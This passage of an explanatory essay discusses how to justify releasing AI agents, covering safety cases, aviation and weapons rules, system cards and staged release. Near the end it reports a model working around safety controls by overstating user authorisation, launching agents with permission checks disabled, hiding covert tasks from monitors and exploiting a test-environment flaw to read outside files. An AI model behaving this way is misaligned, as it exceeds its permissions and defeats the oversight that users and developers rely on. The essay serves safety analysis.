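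MONA's looser form of approval relies on people being able to judge strategies they didn't invent, and the players' comments include at least one example. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero, a far stronger player, first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, and only then retreated it to that square. The advanced pawn left the enemy king weaker, which in one continuation made it worth giving up the queen. The grandmaster hadn't found the idea but called it "clever" on seeing the calculations.

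Some lessons failed. Before a lesson on playing for space while behind in material, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on the concept. After the lesson, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The researchers suspect that players favoured familiar principles over what they had just learned.

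Even after the lessons, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves, so they still couldn't predict it reliably. They had also learned from examples, and Schut and colleagues say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. A team could therefore come to expect such moves and still be unable to write them into a specification. Chess is also a favourable case, because strong engines can confirm that an odd-looking plan is good before anyone spends time learning it. The teachability filter had already removed the concepts that another network couldn't learn, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play would remain surprising however long people studied it.

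## How much evidence justifies release

Even after proofs, tests and lessons, some of what an agent might do will remain unforeseen, and somebody still has to decide whether to release it. People often call this deciding whether to trust the agent, where trust means justified reliance for a stated use under stated assumptions. People rely on an agent when they let something they care about depend on it, and they are justified in doing so if the evidence they have beforehand is good enough, given what could go wrong.

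Confidence is a state of mind and may have no basis. Reliability is a property of the system, whether or not anyone knows about it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a policy on AI in the US military and intelligence services, defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A track record is a list of past results, which may all come from easy cases.

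A carbon monoxide alarm that has stayed silent for six years in a house with no carbon monoxide has made no mistakes. This record is good evidence that it doesn't give false alarms, but no evidence that it would detect the gas. The test button usually checks the battery and the siren, not the sensor. An owner who knows nothing else isn't justified in relying on the alarm overnight, even if it works perfectly.

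Now suppose the manufacturer exposed alarms from the same batch to measured amounts of gas, and their sensors last ten years. The owner has good reason to rely on the alarm, although that alarm has still never been tested on a hard case. The same evidence gives no reason to rely on it to detect smoke, or to detect gas after its tenth year.

Safety engineers call producing the evidence to justify release *assurance*. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes it from prediction. A car's software may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know whether the car would still be safe if its sensors got worse.

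### A safety case for a power grid

Engineers often set out their evidence in a *safety case*, which British nuclear regulation formally introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Engineers divide this broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. They also list *defeaters*, conditions that would make a claim false or its evidence irrelevant.

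Suppose a company has trained an agent to reroute power in a simulated grid by connecting and disconnecting lines. Electricity spreads over every available path, so disconnecting one line changes the flow on the others. The agent has learned to relieve overloaded lines with switching combinations that human operators never used, and the company wants to let it run a small region's real grid.

The company adds a shield, here called the checker, which blocks any change that would overload a line, either immediately or if one more line failed. Suppose three identical parallel lines share 240 megawatts, and each can carry 130. If the agent disconnects one, the other two carry 120 each, within their limits. But if one of those then failed, the last line would carry all 240, so the checker blocks the change.

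The safety case might rest on these claims:

| Claim | Basis | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The checker blocks every change that would cause an overload, now or after one more failure | Proof, within the grid model | The model has the wrong limit for a line |
| The grid model predicts real flows to within 5 percent | Tests against measurements | The agent uses layouts that nobody has measured |
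| The agent keeps the power on as well as the operators do | Tests in the simulator | The real grid behaves differently |
| Operators can take over within two minutes | Tests in drills | Operators get out of practice |
| The agent can do no other serious harm | Judgement | There is a harm that nobody listed |

The claim about the grid model is hardest to support for novel strategies. Engineers may have years of measurements, but only from layouts that people chose. The agent is useful because it finds other layouts, and for those the 5 percent figure is an extrapolation. The proof about the checker relies on the same model, so it is also less convincing for those layouts. The company could restrict the agent to layouts close to the measured ones, then widen the range as engineers collect new measurements.

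The judgement that the agent can do no other serious harm could also be wrong. If the simulator doesn't penalise switching, the agent may learn to operate the same breaker (the heavy switch that disconnects a line) every five minutes. That is 288 times a day, so a breaker rated for 2,000 operations would reach its limit in a week, even though the checker had approved every change. A maintenance engineer would probably have spotted the problem.

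Suppose, for illustration, that the company puts the chance that each claim is false at 0.1, 3, 2, 1 and 10 percent, in the order of the table. However these doubts are related, the chance that at least one claim is false lies between the largest figure, 10 percent, and their sum, 16.1 percent. A perfect proof would lower the upper bound by only 0.1 percentage points. Real companies would struggle to supply such figures, but improving the judgements in a safety case often strengthens it most.

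The company cannot resolve every defeater in a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for AI agents that relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards. Many of its defeaters would be fatal if the case depended only on the agents being unable to do harm. One defeater is that continued use of an agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, so nobody can be sure of having identified every remaining risk. The paper rates this defeater as high and as unresolvable by more evidence or better arguments. Someone therefore has to accept the risk or limit the agent's use.

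Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to agents trained by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) demonstrates one of them on a simulated vehicle that must avoid collisions, conserve energy and limit its time in unsafe zones. It does not test the move from simulation to real operation, the step that matters most for the grid company.

### Civil aviation

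For large airliners, American and European regulators require any failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours, with aircraft systems causing roughly a tenth of them. New designs were to do no worse than one such accident in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

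1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Engineers show that an aircraft is safe enough without flying it for billions of hours. They measure how often parts such as pumps fail, then calculate how likely a part and its backups are to fail together. Software doesn't wear out like a pump, so regulators instead require a stricter development process where a fault would do more damage. For the most critical software, developers trace the code to written requirements and must explain or remove any code that has no matching requirement.

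This is a good defence against unanticipated behaviour in ordinary software, but it doesn't work for a neural network, which has no separate piece of code for each strategy. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of learned systems. It wants applicants to declare the conditions in which a system will operate and to test it in normal, abnormal and extreme cases. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. If people fully and independently verify a tool's outputs, the tool may need no approval.

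EASA suggests asking how the applicant will detect and manage unanticipated behaviour after deployment. It also insists that AI must not lower aviation's safety expectations, but the paper doesn't explain how anyone could show that a neural network meets a one-in-a-billion target.

Much of the European framework is still in draft. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, as well as operations with no human present.

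### Autonomous weapons

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the US Department of Defense's directive on weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. How rigorous the testing must be depends on how serious the consequences would be if the weapon attacked the wrong target or someone interfered with it.

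The directive is more explicit than EASA's paper about checking for surprises before release. It requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" but doesn't describe how to do it. Other provisions allow for surprises that testing misses. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or request input from its operator. Before the military fields a weapon, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found later.

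Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a military version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed.

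In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. The memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could weaken testing. He warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting American or allied forces, and that host countries would then restrict US bases. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published update.

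### AI developers and outside evaluators

AI developers mostly make their own release decisions and explain them in *system cards*, reports on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public but limits Mythos, which has fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, to vetted users. The release decision therefore depends on the model itself, what its safeguards block and who will use it.

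Anthropic released the model despite raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It raised the estimate because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The model card's summary gives no probability for either term, so readers can't compare them with aviation's one in a billion. The previous models' card had said "low" in its summary and "very low" in its main text, until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary.

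Some of the evidence came from Anthropic's use of Mythos 5.1 before release. In rare cases, the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored, which could still mean dozens of cases in a million. The model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains and at completing covert tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, the low count is less reassuring.

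Outside evaluators contribute to these decisions but don't make them. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's assessment that the model poses a low risk in automated AI research, and another partner caught the model exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol was also a judgement, since its measurements were not robust. The commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the company's August risk report but had not.

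Aviation and defence also rely on judgement, but in both fields someone outside the development team can refuse approval. An outside evaluator who can only advise protects the public less, even if the tests are just as good.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can release an agent to a few users first and use what they learn to decide on a wider release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and planned to apply the findings to later releases. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the successor, Mythos 5, also went to selected partners first, while the public got a version with extra safeguards.

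Staged release can supply evidence that no laboratory test can, because real customers and websites do things that testers didn't think of. A failure also affects fewer people than it would in a full release. But the developer gets the evidence while other people bear the consequences of failures, and some of them never agreed to take part. An outage in the grid company's pilot region, for example, would affect residents who had never heard of the agent.

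The arithmetic behind the rule of three gives an idea of the price. If a failure happens in a fraction p of jobs, a pilot needs about 3/p jobs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The average number of failures in a pilot that long is

3/p × p = 3

whatever the value of p. A rarer failure takes longer to find, but finding it this way costs the same number of failures on average. (A developer who stops at the first failure has fewer, provided someone notices it.) Three mistaken refunds are a reasonable price for learning how an office agent behaves, but even one regional blackout may be too many.

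A smaller pilot costs less but is more likely to miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 jobs, a pilot of 10,000 jobs has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. A full release with a million jobs a day would produce about ten such failures a day. Vetted partners may also use an agent differently from the public, so a pilot without failures may be weak evidence of how the agent will behave after full release.

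The grid company could start in "shadow mode", in which the agent proposes changes but the operators decide what to do. This would put nobody at risk and reveal many of the agent's novel strategies. But if the operators don't carry out a plan, nobody finds out how the real grid would have responded, or what the agent would have done next. AIN reports that EASA encourages another approach, "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". That limits the damage, although success with low-risk work may not carry over to high-risk work.

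Releasing an agent in stages is nearly always safer than releasing it to everyone at once. Whether a staged release is better than waiting depends mainly on how bad a single failure could be. If even one failure would be unacceptable, the developer needs a safeguard, such as a shield, in place from the first day to limit the damage. It also matters whether the developer can reverse the release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that people have downloaded.

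### When the evidence expires

Evidence about software can stop applying when the software, its tools or its surroundings change, even though software doesn't wear out like the sensor in a carbon monoxide alarm.

If the grid company retrains its agent, the earlier tests of how well the agent keeps the power on no longer apply, because they measured a different policy. The proof about the checker still holds because it doesn't depend on the policy.

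A new tool can undermine the proof even when the policy stays the same. Suppose the company lets the agent control ten large batteries. The agent could then overload a line without touching a switch, so a checker that examines only switching no longer covers everything the agent can do. There are also about a thousand times as many combinations to test, even if each battery can only charge or discharge. Customers often connect language-model agents to new tools themselves, so the developer may not know that its evidence is out of date.

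Under the US weapons directive, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Countermeasures can change without any change to the weapon. Similarly, KataGo's long record against ordinary opponents became a poor guide once people learned the ring trick. For smaller changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states. This takes time, but the directive also calls for engineers to be able to reprogram weapons quickly, so a fix for one unintended behaviour may be deployed with less evidence behind it than the original had.

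Someone still has to decide what counts as a substantial difference. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed its new model, Claude Opus 5, partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had already rated as very low risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, so Anthropic rated its alignment risk as very low too. Because of the comparison, Anthropic didn't have to build the whole argument again, but any mistake about Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5. By September, Anthropic no longer rated the risk from its newest model as very low.
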